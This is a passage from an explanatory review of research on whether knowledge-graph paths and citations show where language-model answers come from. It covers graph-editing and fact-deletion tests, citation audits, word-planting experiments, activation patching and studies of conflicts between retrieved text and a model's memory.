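Dell'Oro applied the editing test to graph paths, using 1,462 WebQSP questions, in the master's thesis *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Politecnico di Milano).

Dell'Oro made four altered versions of each question's graph. In the first three, a language model replaced most correct answers with a slightly different, significantly different or comical alternative, while years and numbers changed by fixed amounts. In the fourth, most answers became meaningless strings of eight characters. Each replacement applied everywhere in the graph, so the original answer was no longer there for the model to read. An answer counted as

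- *adherent* if it matched the altered graph,
- *resistant* if it matched the original answer, and
- *incorrect* if it matched neither.

In the thesis, Dell'Oro set out to compare RoG, Think-on-Graph and Graph Constrained Reasoning (GCR), which restricts a trained model to writing paths that exist in the graph. Think-on-Graph found no path for 77 per cent of questions with GPT-4.1-nano and 50 per cent with the larger GPT-4.1, so Dell'Oro left it out of the main comparison. The set-up may have been the cause, because Tan and colleagues list 76.2 per cent accuracy for Think-on-Graph on WebQSP with an older model. But the method answers from the model's memory when its search runs out of options, so accuracy alone doesn't show how often it lacked a useful path.

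The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-nano in per cent. Without a graph, the model answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly.

| Answers in the graph | RoG: adherent | RoG: resistant | RoG: incorrect | GCR: adherent | GCR: resistant | GCR: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | – | 20 | 87 | – | 13 |
| Slightly altered | 50 | 21 | 30 | 64 | 10 | 26 |
| Significantly altered | 39 | 20 | 41 | 52 | 11 | 37 |
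| Comical | 42 | 25 | 33 | 63 | 10 | 27 |
| Meaningless | 7 | 35 | 58 | 24 | 21 | 55 |

The RoG columns are the easiest to interpret because RoG plans its paths from the question and relation names, so changing the entities doesn't affect its plans. In all five versions, 87 per cent of questions had at least one path that led to the answer. Adherence fell to 50 per cent with slight changes to the entities and 7 per cent with meaningless strings. It would have stayed at about 80 per cent if the model had simply read off the end of the path, so how the model used a path depended on what was at the end.

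Dell’Oro also looked at questions that the model could answer without the graph and for which it had a usable path. With slight changes, the model switched from its correct answer to the false one 57 per cent of the time with RoG and 72 per cent with GCR. This is good evidence that paths often influence the answer even when the model can answer without them. With meaningless strings, the figures were only 8 and 28 per cent.

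A resistant answer almost certainly came from memory. But as in the "Bonn" case, it doesn't show that the model would also have ignored the original path. It is also sensible to reject a meaningless string as someone's birthplace.

With RoG, the larger model resisted the meaningless strings in 57 per cent of cases, against 35 per cent for the smaller one. It could also already answer more of the questions without a graph, scoring 76 per cent. However, Dell'Oro tested the larger model on only 86 questions, and the confidence interval for the 57 per cent figure runs from 47 to 67 per cent.

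GCR's adherence was about 15 points higher than RoG's on average, but this doesn't show that its paths explain answers better. GCR gives the answering model ten paths and candidate answers, while RoG starts from at most three plans, so GCR's score may be higher simply because its prompt repeats the false answer more often. The "incorrect" columns also include some reasonable answers, such as a model saying that Eleanor Roosevelt died in New York City when the dataset's answer was Manhattan.

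### Deleting a needed fact

In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave when the path is incomplete. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, a small set of facts that was enough to answer a question, then deleted one fact. The prompt allowed the models to reply that the facts were insufficient.

One of their benchmarks, CLUTRR, consists of stories about invented families. If Anna is Ben's sister and Ben is Carl's father, then Anna is Carl's aunt. Without the second fact, nothing connects Anna to Carl, and the model can't know the answer from training. Three of the smaller models still named a relationship in 58 to 61 per cent of such cases, and the two models with 32 billion parameters did so in 21 to 25 per cent. A system that displayed the remaining facts beside such an answer would present a guess as a deduction.

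On WebQSP, deleting a fact left 636 questions with no answer at the end of the path. The seven models responded as follows:

| Response | Share of the 636 questions, by model |
|---|---|
| Said the facts were insufficient | 56.8–74.5% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 11.6–34.0% |
| Gave a right answer that other facts in the prompt named | 6.0–15.3% |
| Gave a right answer that the prompt did not fully name | 0.0–4.7% |

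Few of the right answers here came from memory, although GPT-4.1-nano could answer 58 per cent of WebQSP from memory in Dell'Oro's test. The models were different, but the prompt probably mattered too, since the prompt here let the models abstain. Canedo likewise found that models mostly stopped using their own knowledge when the prompt told them to. The other right answers may have come from facts in the context that weren't on the path, so a model that still gives the same answer after a path is removed isn't necessarily relying on memory.

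Extra facts can matter as much as missing ones. On CLUTRR, the models lost 19 to 56 per cent of their accuracy when two irrelevant facts about people on the path were added. Canedo's irrelevant facts had almost no effect, but they came from unrelated questions, so the models could easily ignore them. A fact about Ben's other relatives is more likely to mislead a model. Some of the loss may also come from models abstaining, which the prompt still allowed. Whatever the reason, if adding two facts beside the path changes the answer, the path is an incomplete explanation, and a user who sees only the path won't know about those facts.

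### When a fixed rule can follow the path

Jwa and colleagues also asked how often a program could derive the answer from the graph without a language model. For WebQSP, the program finds the ten training questions most similar to the new one and follows the chain of relations that annotators recorded most often for them. For "who did vladimir lenin marry?", the chain leads from Lenin to a marriage record and then to Nadezhda Krupskaya.

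The program's check passes if the winning chain has at least 60 per cent of the vote, leads to an answer and meets any further conditions the program recognises in the question. A stricter gate also requires exactly one derived answer. Jwa and colleagues fixed both rules in advance and tested them on 500 new WebQSP questions and 1,501 from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a set of more complex questions built from WebQSP's. They used a higher voting threshold for CWQ.

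| Rule | WebQSP: questions answered | WebQSP: answers right | CWQ: questions answered | CWQ: answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check passes | 44.4% | 81.5% | 9.7% | 62.1% |
| The check passes with one derived answer | 17.6% | 89.8% | 4.9% | 95.9% |

The percentages of right answers in the last row are based on only 88 and 73 answers, but they are high on both benchmarks. However, the gate leaves more than four fifths of WebQSP questions and about 95 per cent of CWQ questions unanswered.

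When the program answers, the path causes its answer, because the program has nothing else to draw on, but the answer can still be wrong. On WebQSP's standard test questions, the program's interpretation of the question matched an annotated one in only 79.3 per cent of the cases that passed. When Jwa and colleagues replaced the entity at the end of a needed WebQSP fact with a false one, the program returned an undetected wrong answer for 43.1 per cent of the questions, and the path was still a faithful explanation of that answer, as in the Bonn example.

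The gate doesn't clearly improve accuracy either. Of the standard WebQSP questions that passed it, the program answered 91.3 per cent correctly and GPT-5 with reasoning 90.6 per cent. The program's advantage is that we know how it reached its answers.

For most questions, this kind of program could not reliably get from the graph to the answer. A language model that answers them may be interpreting the question better than the program does, or adding knowledge of its own. For 19.3 per cent of CWQ's test questions, the graphs that Jwa and colleagues took from RoG don't lead to any correct answer, so no path from those graphs can fully account for a correct answer that a system gives.

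### The order of the facts

A set of triples has no order, and a program that follows links will reach the same answer whatever order the triples are listed in. A language model reads them as a sequence, so the order can affect its answer.

The largest effect comes from *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (Vajda, 2026). Vajda trained a small model to read graphs as ordinary text and tested it on an artificial task of finding information hidden in a graph. Changing only the order of the entities shifted accuracy by up to 56.7 points. Vajda's alternative restarts word position numbering for each entity and gives the model the graph's structure separately, so the order of the entities can't affect the answer. Accuracy with this method stayed flat as the input grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

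The effect is smaller in more typical tests. Shuffling the facts lowered the scores of Jwa and colleagues' models by 5 to 25 points on CLUTRR and by 0.2 to 13.7 points on three other benchmarks, including WebQSP. Canedo found no measurable effect from placing the path's triples together instead of scattering them through the prompt. The average score changed by 0.006 over 3,000 trials with six models, and the result was similar with 200 triples in the prompt.

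Path length may explain part of the disagreement, because CLUTRR's questions can require eight facts and few of Canedo's needed four or more. An average can also stay the same while individual answers change in both directions.

The way a system writes out the triples can also matter. Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues (2025), in *KG-LLM-Bench*, tested seven models on graphs in five text formats and found that format changed overall accuracy by up to 17.5 points. Their tasks included counting an entity's relations and finding the shortest path between two entities. Canedo, however, found no effect of format on questions that needed several steps.

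Markowitz and colleagues also replaced the names of countries with invented ones, which changed overall performance by only 0.2 per cent. They conclude that models don't rely heavily on memory when they read a graph. But most of their questions were about a random sample of a larger graph, such as how many diplomatic relations Uruguay has in that sample. A model couldn't have answered these from memory, so the result is weak evidence about whether models rely on memory for questions like the one about the Elbe.

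Suppose a system gives the right answer when the facts in its prompt are in one order and a wrong answer when they are in another. The user could see the same path both times, so the path can't fully explain either answer. The change is also evidence that the model used the prompt, because an answer that came only from training shouldn't depend on the order of those facts. Order effects therefore cast more doubt on whether the model followed the path to its answer than on whether it used the prompt.

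Listing a path in order can also give the model a shortcut. In "Elbe → *country of mouth* → Germany → *capital* → Berlin", the answer is the last entity, so a model could get the question right by copying it, without connecting the two facts. Shuffling the triples and adding an irrelevant one at the end would expose a model that does this.

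## Does a citation show where the answer came from?

Chat assistants and search engines show numbered citations more often than graph paths. A citation links one statement to one document, so readers may assume the statement came from that document. Whether the citation can show where the statement came from depends partly on when the system attached it.

### How a citation gets attached

Wallat and colleagues describe several designs, which come down to three ways of attaching a citation:

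- *Later search*: the model answers from memory, and the system then searches for documents that back the answer.
- *Second pass*: the model reads retrieved documents and writes an answer without citations. A separate step then finds sources for the finished sentences, without regard to what the model read.
- *Written with the answer*: the prompt tells the model to cite the retrieved documents as it writes.

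Wallat and colleagues call the citations from a later search or a second pass unfaithful by design. This is clearly right for a later search, which finds documents that the model never saw. It is less clear for a second pass, which may cite a document that the model did read and use. But even then, the second pass chooses the document because it matches the finished text, and would choose the same one if the model had answered from memory.

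These designs still appeal to developers who care mainly about support. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches on four datasets. Adding citations after writing the answer covered more of its statements, with competitive correctness, while writing them with the answer made the citations more precise. A developer who wants a citation on every sentence therefore has a reason to choose a design that can't guarantee faithfulness.

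Writing the citation with the answer makes faithfulness possible but doesn't guarantee it. A language model writes from left to right, so it has already written an answer such as "Berlin" when it chooses the citation number that follows. That choice could depend on where the model got the answer, or only on which document contains it.

### What audits of support find

Most evaluations of citations check whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim came from that page. Recent audits have concentrated on deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a long report with citations.

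*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the cited links worked and at least 80 per cent of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims, depending on the model. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

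Some of these failures may come from the scoring. The program that extracts citations applies each one to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so it may test a page against sentences that the citation was not meant to cover.

Other audits give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one benchmark on which 78 to 94 per cent of citations were accurate, and another on which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers in answers to biomedical questions. The papers fully supported the claim in 37.4 per cent of cases and partly supported it in 46.7 per cent. The remaining 15.9 per cent of citations pointed to the wrong paper, though a second AI judge put that figure at 10.6 per cent. These numbers aren't comparable,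 because the systems and the scoring differ, but a reader can't assume that a cited page supports the sentence that cites it.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the origin of such errors in three open research systems. Citations supported 58.7 per cent of claims in the best system and 28.5 and 7.1 per cent in the other two. Each system has several agents that pass notes to one another, so the researchers compared each agent's output with the notes it had received. In the best system, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final report arose in the agent that assembles it. Most of these were citation errors, such as using a note that had no source or leaving out one of the sources. When the researchers told this agent not to use information without a citation, the share of supported claims rose by about five percentage points.

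This method comes closer to tracing an answer's origin than an ordinary audit. But it links a sentence to a note because their contents match, and nobody tested whether removing the note would make the sentence disappear. As with any measure of support, a system could get a perfect score while drawing every answer from memory.

### Planting the answer's words in other documents

Wallat and colleagues tried to detect such cases with an experiment on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write cited answers. They used 1,444 questions that people had typed into a search engine, and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had three steps:

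1. The model answers the question with citations.
2. The experimenters take a cited statement, typically about four tokens long, and append it to a document that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers again, and the experimenters check whether it now cites the altered document for the same statement.

One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The experimenters added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer as before and cited the Nixon passage alongside two others.

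| Document that received the words | Tests | Statement reappeared | Altered document cited | Share of reappearances | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The published figures of 12, 57 and 55 per cent exclude tests in which the statement did not reappear, because those tests had no matching citation to compare. The last column includes them as cases where the model didn't cite the altered document.

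The 57 per cent is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of all its citations that were unfaithful. Yet Wallat and colleagues write that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats this as a finding about current retrieval systems in general. Suppose a model always cites the document it used, but also cites any document to which someone has added the words of its answer. It would score 100 per cent on this test, even though all its citations of unaltered documents were faithful.

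Two features of Command R+ may also have raised the figures. It cited about three of the five documents for a typical statement, so it could add a bad citation without dropping a good one. With Cohere's standard prompt, the model first writes an answer without citations and then a cited version, which resembles a second pass. The result may not carry over to models that write the answer and the citations together.

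### A control with nothing planted

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a comparison that the original lacked. A model might have cited the altered document even without the extra words. They therefore measured

attributable rate = P(cited | words planted) − P(cited | nothing planted)

They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so an altered passage could gain a citation only by taking it from another passage. From each cited sentence, they planted the four consecutive words with the most letters in total.

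In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After the experimenters added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

The table gives the attributable rates in percentage points. The first three columns count a citation only if it is attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words, while the last column counts any citation of the altered passage.

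| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage | Unrelated passage | Passage cited for another sentence | The same, counting any citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 | −10.4 |

For retrieved but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by construction. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and Khan and Bhuyan set the model to always pick its most likely continuation, so the model repeats its original answer. For unrelated passages, they had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2 per cent.

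The last column shows why a control matters. The experimenters had chosen passages that the model already cited for something else, so the control rate was 100 per cent and planting the words could not raise it. Without that control, the model's citing these passages in 79 to 90 per cent of tests with the words planted would look like strong evidence of bad citing.

This control is not a reason to dismiss the 55 per cent that Wallat and colleagues found for such documents, because they counted a citation only if it was attached to the planted statement, as in the third column, where the control rate is close to zero. The 57 per cent figure is for documents that the model had not cited at all, so its control rate should also be low.

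It may not be exactly zero, though, because nobody reran Command R+ on unchanged prompts. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) regenerated answers with GPT-5.4 from identical inputs in *CITECHOICE*, and 15 per cent of the decisions about whether to cite a particular page changed. Those pages contained the answer, so the decisions were probably closer than most, but a rerun of Command R+ would have shown how much of the 55 and 57 per cent was random variation.

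Khan and Bhuyan's 14.0 per cent is not a correction of the earlier 57 per cent, because the two studies used different models and Khan and Bhuyan scored every test, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer. The rule of one citation per sentence probably contributes to the difference too, since adding a citation is easier than replacing one. The rates also vary a lot between datasets, and RAGTruth, which uses ordinary web text, had by far the lowest rate for uncited passages. So neither study gives a general rate for language models.

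Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers improves its citations. They compared the Qwen model with three search agents that other groups had built from it by reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' rates for uncited passages ranged from 1.6 points lower to 4.3 points higher than the original model's. The only statistically reliable difference was a 3.0-point increase for the agent R-Search on RAGTruth.

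This isn't surprising, because such a reward doesn't penalize wrong citations. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement. It also gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' own searching, and they might cite differently when they search for themselves.

### What a moved citation shows

Both studies treat a citation of planted words as a sign of post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that this is an interpretation. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it could just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

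A more basic problem is that the experiment tests only how the model chooses a citation, not how it arrives at the answer. In the Joker case, the model may have taken the name from the passage about Ledger and then chosen a citation by matching words. The citation of the cartoon would be wrong, but the answer would still have come from a retrieved passage. The citation could have moved in the same way if the model had recalled Ledger's name from training. A moved citation therefore shows that surface matching affects where citations go, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

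Matching words can't be the whole explanation either, because the document's subject also mattered. Command R+ cited relevant documents with planted words far more often than unrelated ones. Most of the Qwen model's citations stayed with the original passage, but that isn't evidence that they were faithful. The original passage usually contains the same words and more, so a model that only matched text would often keep citing it too.

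A citation chosen by matching will still identify the true source if the answer came from a passage and no other passage contains similar words. Matching goes wrong when several passages contain similar words, or when the model answered from memory and a passage happens to agree.

To show that their altered documents mostly don't contain the claims they were cited for, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited an altered document and reran them with fewer documents. When the model was given only the altered document, it produced the statement again in 14 to 21 per cent of cases. When it was given documents that it had originally cited for the statement, it did so in 30 to 43 per cent. A model that answered purely from memory should produce the statement about equally often either way, so the gap suggests that the original documents contributed to some answers. But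 the gap could also arise because the model was less likely to answer when its only document was irrelevant.

Abbas and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models attach citations to recalled facts. When they edited numbers and dates in the passages, the models still gave the original value in some claims, so they must have recalled it. The four larger models for which they report citation rates attached citations to 89 to 100 per cent of these recalled claims. They did so about as often for claims that followed the edited passages, so a reader could infer almost nothing from a citation about whether the model had used the passages.

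Such claims were uncommon. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters made 35 claims from memory and 390 from the passages. But these counts come from a test in which the passages contradicted the model's memory. When the two agree, as they usually do for well-known facts, the model may rely on memory more or less often, which these experiments can't measure. Nobody yet knows what share of ordinary citations is unfaithful.

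### Inside a model as it chooses a citation

Another approach is to look at the model's internal computations. Van Dort and Heuss (June 2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, using *activation patching*. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Patching copies some of them from one run into another to find out which ones affect the output.

They began by asking the model the same question twice, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" One prompt included a relevant document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other included a sentence of the same form about a different subject. Both prompts told the model to cite the document if it used it and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. After "Kampala", the model therefore tended to write an opening bracket for a citation when the document was relevant and a full stop when it was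 not.

Let *D* be the raw score that the model gives the bracket minus the raw score it gives the full stop. Van Dort and Heuss copied the activations of one component of the model from the relevant run into the irrelevant one and computed

score = (*D* after patching − *D* irrelevant) / (*D* relevant − *D* irrelevant)

For example, if *D* is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and patching raises the −2 to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the component's activations restored half of the difference. Copying activations the other way, from the irrelevant-document run into the relevant-document run, shows how much citing depends on the component.

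Copying the activations at the entity's name in the question, "Uganda", was enough to restore or disrupt citing, even though the question is the same in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss think that these activations mark the name as one that also occurs in the document. Later parts of the model then build on this signal. Disrupting one particular attention head removed more than 60 per cent of the tendency to cite, while restoring any single head usually recovered only 10 to 30 per cent. Citing seems to require several conditions at once, so it is easier to disrupt than to restore.

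The activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", had some effect on the citation but were not among the most important. One would expect them to be decisive if the citation depended on how the model had arrived at the answer. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may choose citations by a separate process that runs alongside answering and relies heavily on matching names.

They tested this by strengthening or weakening the effects of the components they had found. Strengthening those that promote citing by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. Weakening those that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the components control citing. But across the full dataset, strengthening them also added some citations of irrelevant documents. On HotpotQA, where the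 model has to cite exactly the right set of documents, strengthening them raised the success rate only from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent. The components seem to affect how readily the model cites more than how well it picks the source.

An important limitation of the experiment is that matching names was enough to tell the relevant document from the irrelevant one. In each pair of runs, the relevant document named the entity in the question and the irrelevant one was about something else. A better test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. If the model cited it as readily as the one about Kampala, that would be much stronger evidence that it chooses citations by matching names. The study also covers only one fairly small model, and its main results come from prompts with a single short document.

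Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much that process overlaps with citing. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) suggests that someone could check. It reports important differences between the components models use to answer from the context and from memory, and identifies a few attention heads that point to the source passage when a model answers from the context. A citation that depended on those heads would be much better evidence of where the answer came from than one that depended on a matching name.

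### Citations also depend on presentation

Sometimes two documents support a claim equally well, and the model has to choose which to cite and how often. Selvam and Ghosh studied this choice with a GPT-5.4 agent that searched the web to answer everyday questions. They found 113 pairs of pages, each from a single search, that appeared to support the same fact, and people later confirmed 103 of them.

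For each pair of pages, they kept the record of the agent's searches fixed, changed only the order of the pages or the layout of one of them, and had the model write its final answer again. The layout test compared two rewrites of the same content, one in continuous prose and the other with headings and lists or a table.

The structured version received an average of 0.50 more citations per answer. The total number of citations did not rise, and the other page in the pair kept about as many as before. One page about passport rules received no citations as prose and three or four with a structured layout. The model was also 4.5 percentage points more likely to cite the structured version at all, but this difference could be due to chance.

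The agent cited 85.1 per cent of the pages that first appeared at the top of a list of search results and 42.8 per cent of those that first appeared fifth. The effect of order was much smaller than this 42.3-point gap. Moving a page above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 points in the main test and not at all in a second test with 56 new pairs. Much of the gap probably arose because search engines tend to put better pages first.

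Selvam and Ghosh point out that they measured how much visible credit each page received, not how much the model relied on it. The model may have relied more on the structured page, perhaps because its facts were easier to find. A follow-up analysis makes this less likely, because changing the layout made little difference to how often the answers stated facts that both pages supported. It doesn't rule this out, since the model could have taken the same fact from a different page when the layout changed. Either way, a page cited four times hasn't necessarily contributed more to the answer than a page cited once.

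### Is support enough?

One might reply that this matters little to a reader who can check the claim. Such a reader needs only good evidence for it on the cited page, which Worledge and colleagues call corroboration. That evidence is a reason to believe the claim, however the model arrived at it.

This reply works well against the planting experiments. The Nixon passage doesn't support a claim about *Rocky*, so checking support would catch that citation without a test of faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan worry that a reader will find the answer's words in the altered passage and be reassured, but anyone who reads the passage will see a cartoon summary with a stray phrase at the end. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the recalled claims cite passages that give a different number, which a reader would also notice. Only a test of faithfulness could catch a citation that supports the claim but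 had no influence on it, and the planting experiments don't count those citations.

Developers can also make citations easier to check by having models quote the source word for word, so that a program can compare the quotation with the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models do this for clinical claims. GPT-5-mini gave a citation for all 568 of its claims, and the quotations passed the comparison for 99.1 per cent of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a citation for at most 78.8 per cent of its claims, and a quotation that passed for 59.7 per cent.

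An accurate quotation may still not justify the claim it is cited for. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) took 198 claims that matched their cited passages and paired each with an overstated version, for example one that was broader or sounded more certain. Four AI judges then scored how well the passage supported each version. With an ordinary prompt about support, they failed to score the matching version higher in 47.2 per cent of cases. Telling them to consider the strength of the claim reduced this failure rate to 24.5 per cent. If automatic checks miss this many overstatements, readers still have to do much of the checking themselves.

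The reply is weakest when the reader needs to know about evidence that the system didn't cite. Suppose ten studies have tested a drug and only one found a benefit. A model recalls from training that the drug works, and the system then searches for a source and finds the one favourable study. The citation supports the claim, but a search for support can also turn up a source for many false claims, so finding one is weak evidence that the claim is true. A reader who knew the system had chosen the citation this way would have a reason to look for the other nine studies.

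## What happens when the retrieved text contradicts what the model learned in training?

When the retrieved passage and the model's memory both give "Berlin", the answer can't show which of them produced it. If the passage gives "Bonn" instead, the two sources lead to different answers, and the output shows which one prevailed. Researchers call such a disagreement a *knowledge conflict*. They create conflicts deliberately, usually in four steps:

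1. Ask the model the question without any retrieved text and record its closed-book answer.
2. Find or write a passage that answers the question, and make it give a different name, number or date.
3. Ask the question again with this passage in the prompt.
4. Count how many answers follow the passage, how many repeat the closed-book answer, and how many do neither.

Dell'Oro ran this experiment with false facts in a graph. Researchers had already been running it with ordinary passages, and their results have varied widely, mostly because they have written the false text in different ways.

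### From swapped names to convincing passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. In a passage about the First World War, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They trained versions of T5, an early language model, to answer questions from passages, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly from the unaltered passage. They didn't record what the models answered without a passage. But the swap removed every mention of "Germany" as the answer, so a model that still answered "Germany" was presumably relying on what it learned in training.

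Their measure, which later studies adopted, is

memorisation ratio = (original answers) / (original answers + substitute answers)

The memorisation ratio leaves out answers that match neither the altered passage nor the original answer. If a model follows the altered passage 50 times in 100, repeats the original answer 20 times and gives some other answer 30 times, its ratio is 20/70, or 29 per cent.

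A T5 model trained on search-engine questions rarely followed the altered passage more than half the time. Its memorisation ratio was 29.5 per cent on questions from its training set, but only 1.5 per cent on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. The "memory" was therefore mostly of answers learned in training for the task, and much less of general knowledge from pretraining. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent for the smallest model to at least 50 per cent for the largest.

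Longpre and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the answer in the text with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This created no conflict, but at least 15 per cent of the answers still matched neither name. Some of these were correct but failed a strict word-for-word comparison. An answer that matches neither the original nor the substitute is therefore poor evidence that a conflict between the text and the model's training affected the result.

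Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models resisted passages with swapped names because the edited text made little sense. One edited passage called London the capital of the USA but kept the reference to the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write entirely new passages supporting the opposing answer. One of these describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions the royal palace there and an official government website.

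Xie and colleagues were also more careful about establishing what each model remembered. They asked the model for a closed-book answer and the background facts behind it, then showed it those facts as evidence and asked the question again. On PopQA, a benchmark of questions about people, places and works, models changed their answer in 2.3 to 16.6 per cent of cases, even though they had supplied the evidence themselves. Xie and colleagues dropped these questions because the model's memory was evidently not firm.

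In the main experiment, the models chose between the remembered answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". The table gives memorisation ratios on PopQA in per cent, for different numbers of passages on each side.

| Passages for the remembered answer | Passages for the opposing answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
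| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 83.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 91.7 |

When the prompt contained only opposing passages, the models almost always gave up their own answer, nearly the opposite of what the swapped names had suggested. When the prompt contained passages for both answers, Xie and colleagues reported a "strong confirmation bias" towards memory, but the evidence for it is mixed. With one passage for each answer, ChatGPT picked its remembered answer slightly less than half the time, about as often as a model with no preference would. With two for each, all eight models favoured memory, picking the remembered answer between 53.9 and 75.7 per cent of the time. The order of the passages could have a larger effect. Llama2-7B picked its remembered answer 33.3 per cent of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8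 per cent when it came second.

If what a model learned in training helps determine which of two passages it follows, a citation of that passage gives only part of the reason for the answer. The model may have taken the answer from the passage, and removing the passage might well change the answer. But a model that had learned something different could have followed the other passage, and the citation doesn't show this.

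### How wrong the text is, and how sure the model was

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested what makes a model adopt a document's answer over its own. They collected 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts. They changed doses, records and figures in the news to between a tenth and ten times the true value, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with slightly different, significantly different or comical ones, a scale that Dell'Oro later used for graphs.

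One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It answered 30 mg with the correct document and 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg.

The table shows what six models did when only one of the two sources was right, in per cent.

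| Model | Memory right, text false: followed text | Memory right, text false: kept memory | Memory right, text false: neither | Memory wrong, text right: followed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
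| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

Only two of the six models overrode their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time", the figure the abstract gives for models in general. All six followed true text much more often than false text, but this doesn't mean they can tell the two apart. Some of the false values were absurd, and a model that gets a question wrong from memory is probably less sure of its answer.

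Wu and colleagues found that models followed the text less often as its value moved further from the truth. They varied the value while keeping the question the same, so it is fair to call this effect causal. They also found that for every 10-point rise in the probability a model had given its closed-book answer, the rate of following the text fell by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject area. This second finding is only a correlation, because they did not vary the model's confidence, and questions answered with high confidence may differ from the others in many ways, such as how famous their subjects are.

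GPT-4 also followed the text less often when the prompt encouraged it to use its own judgement than when the prompt required it to follow the text strictly. GPT-4o followed the false document 58.2 per cent of the time, but only 38.3 per cent when the prompt included four more documents on similar topics. Some of those documents may have contained the true value, which would make the drop less surprising.

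A model therefore has no single rate of following false text. If Wu and colleagues had used only small errors, every figure in the second column of the table would probably have been higher.

### FaithEval and newer models

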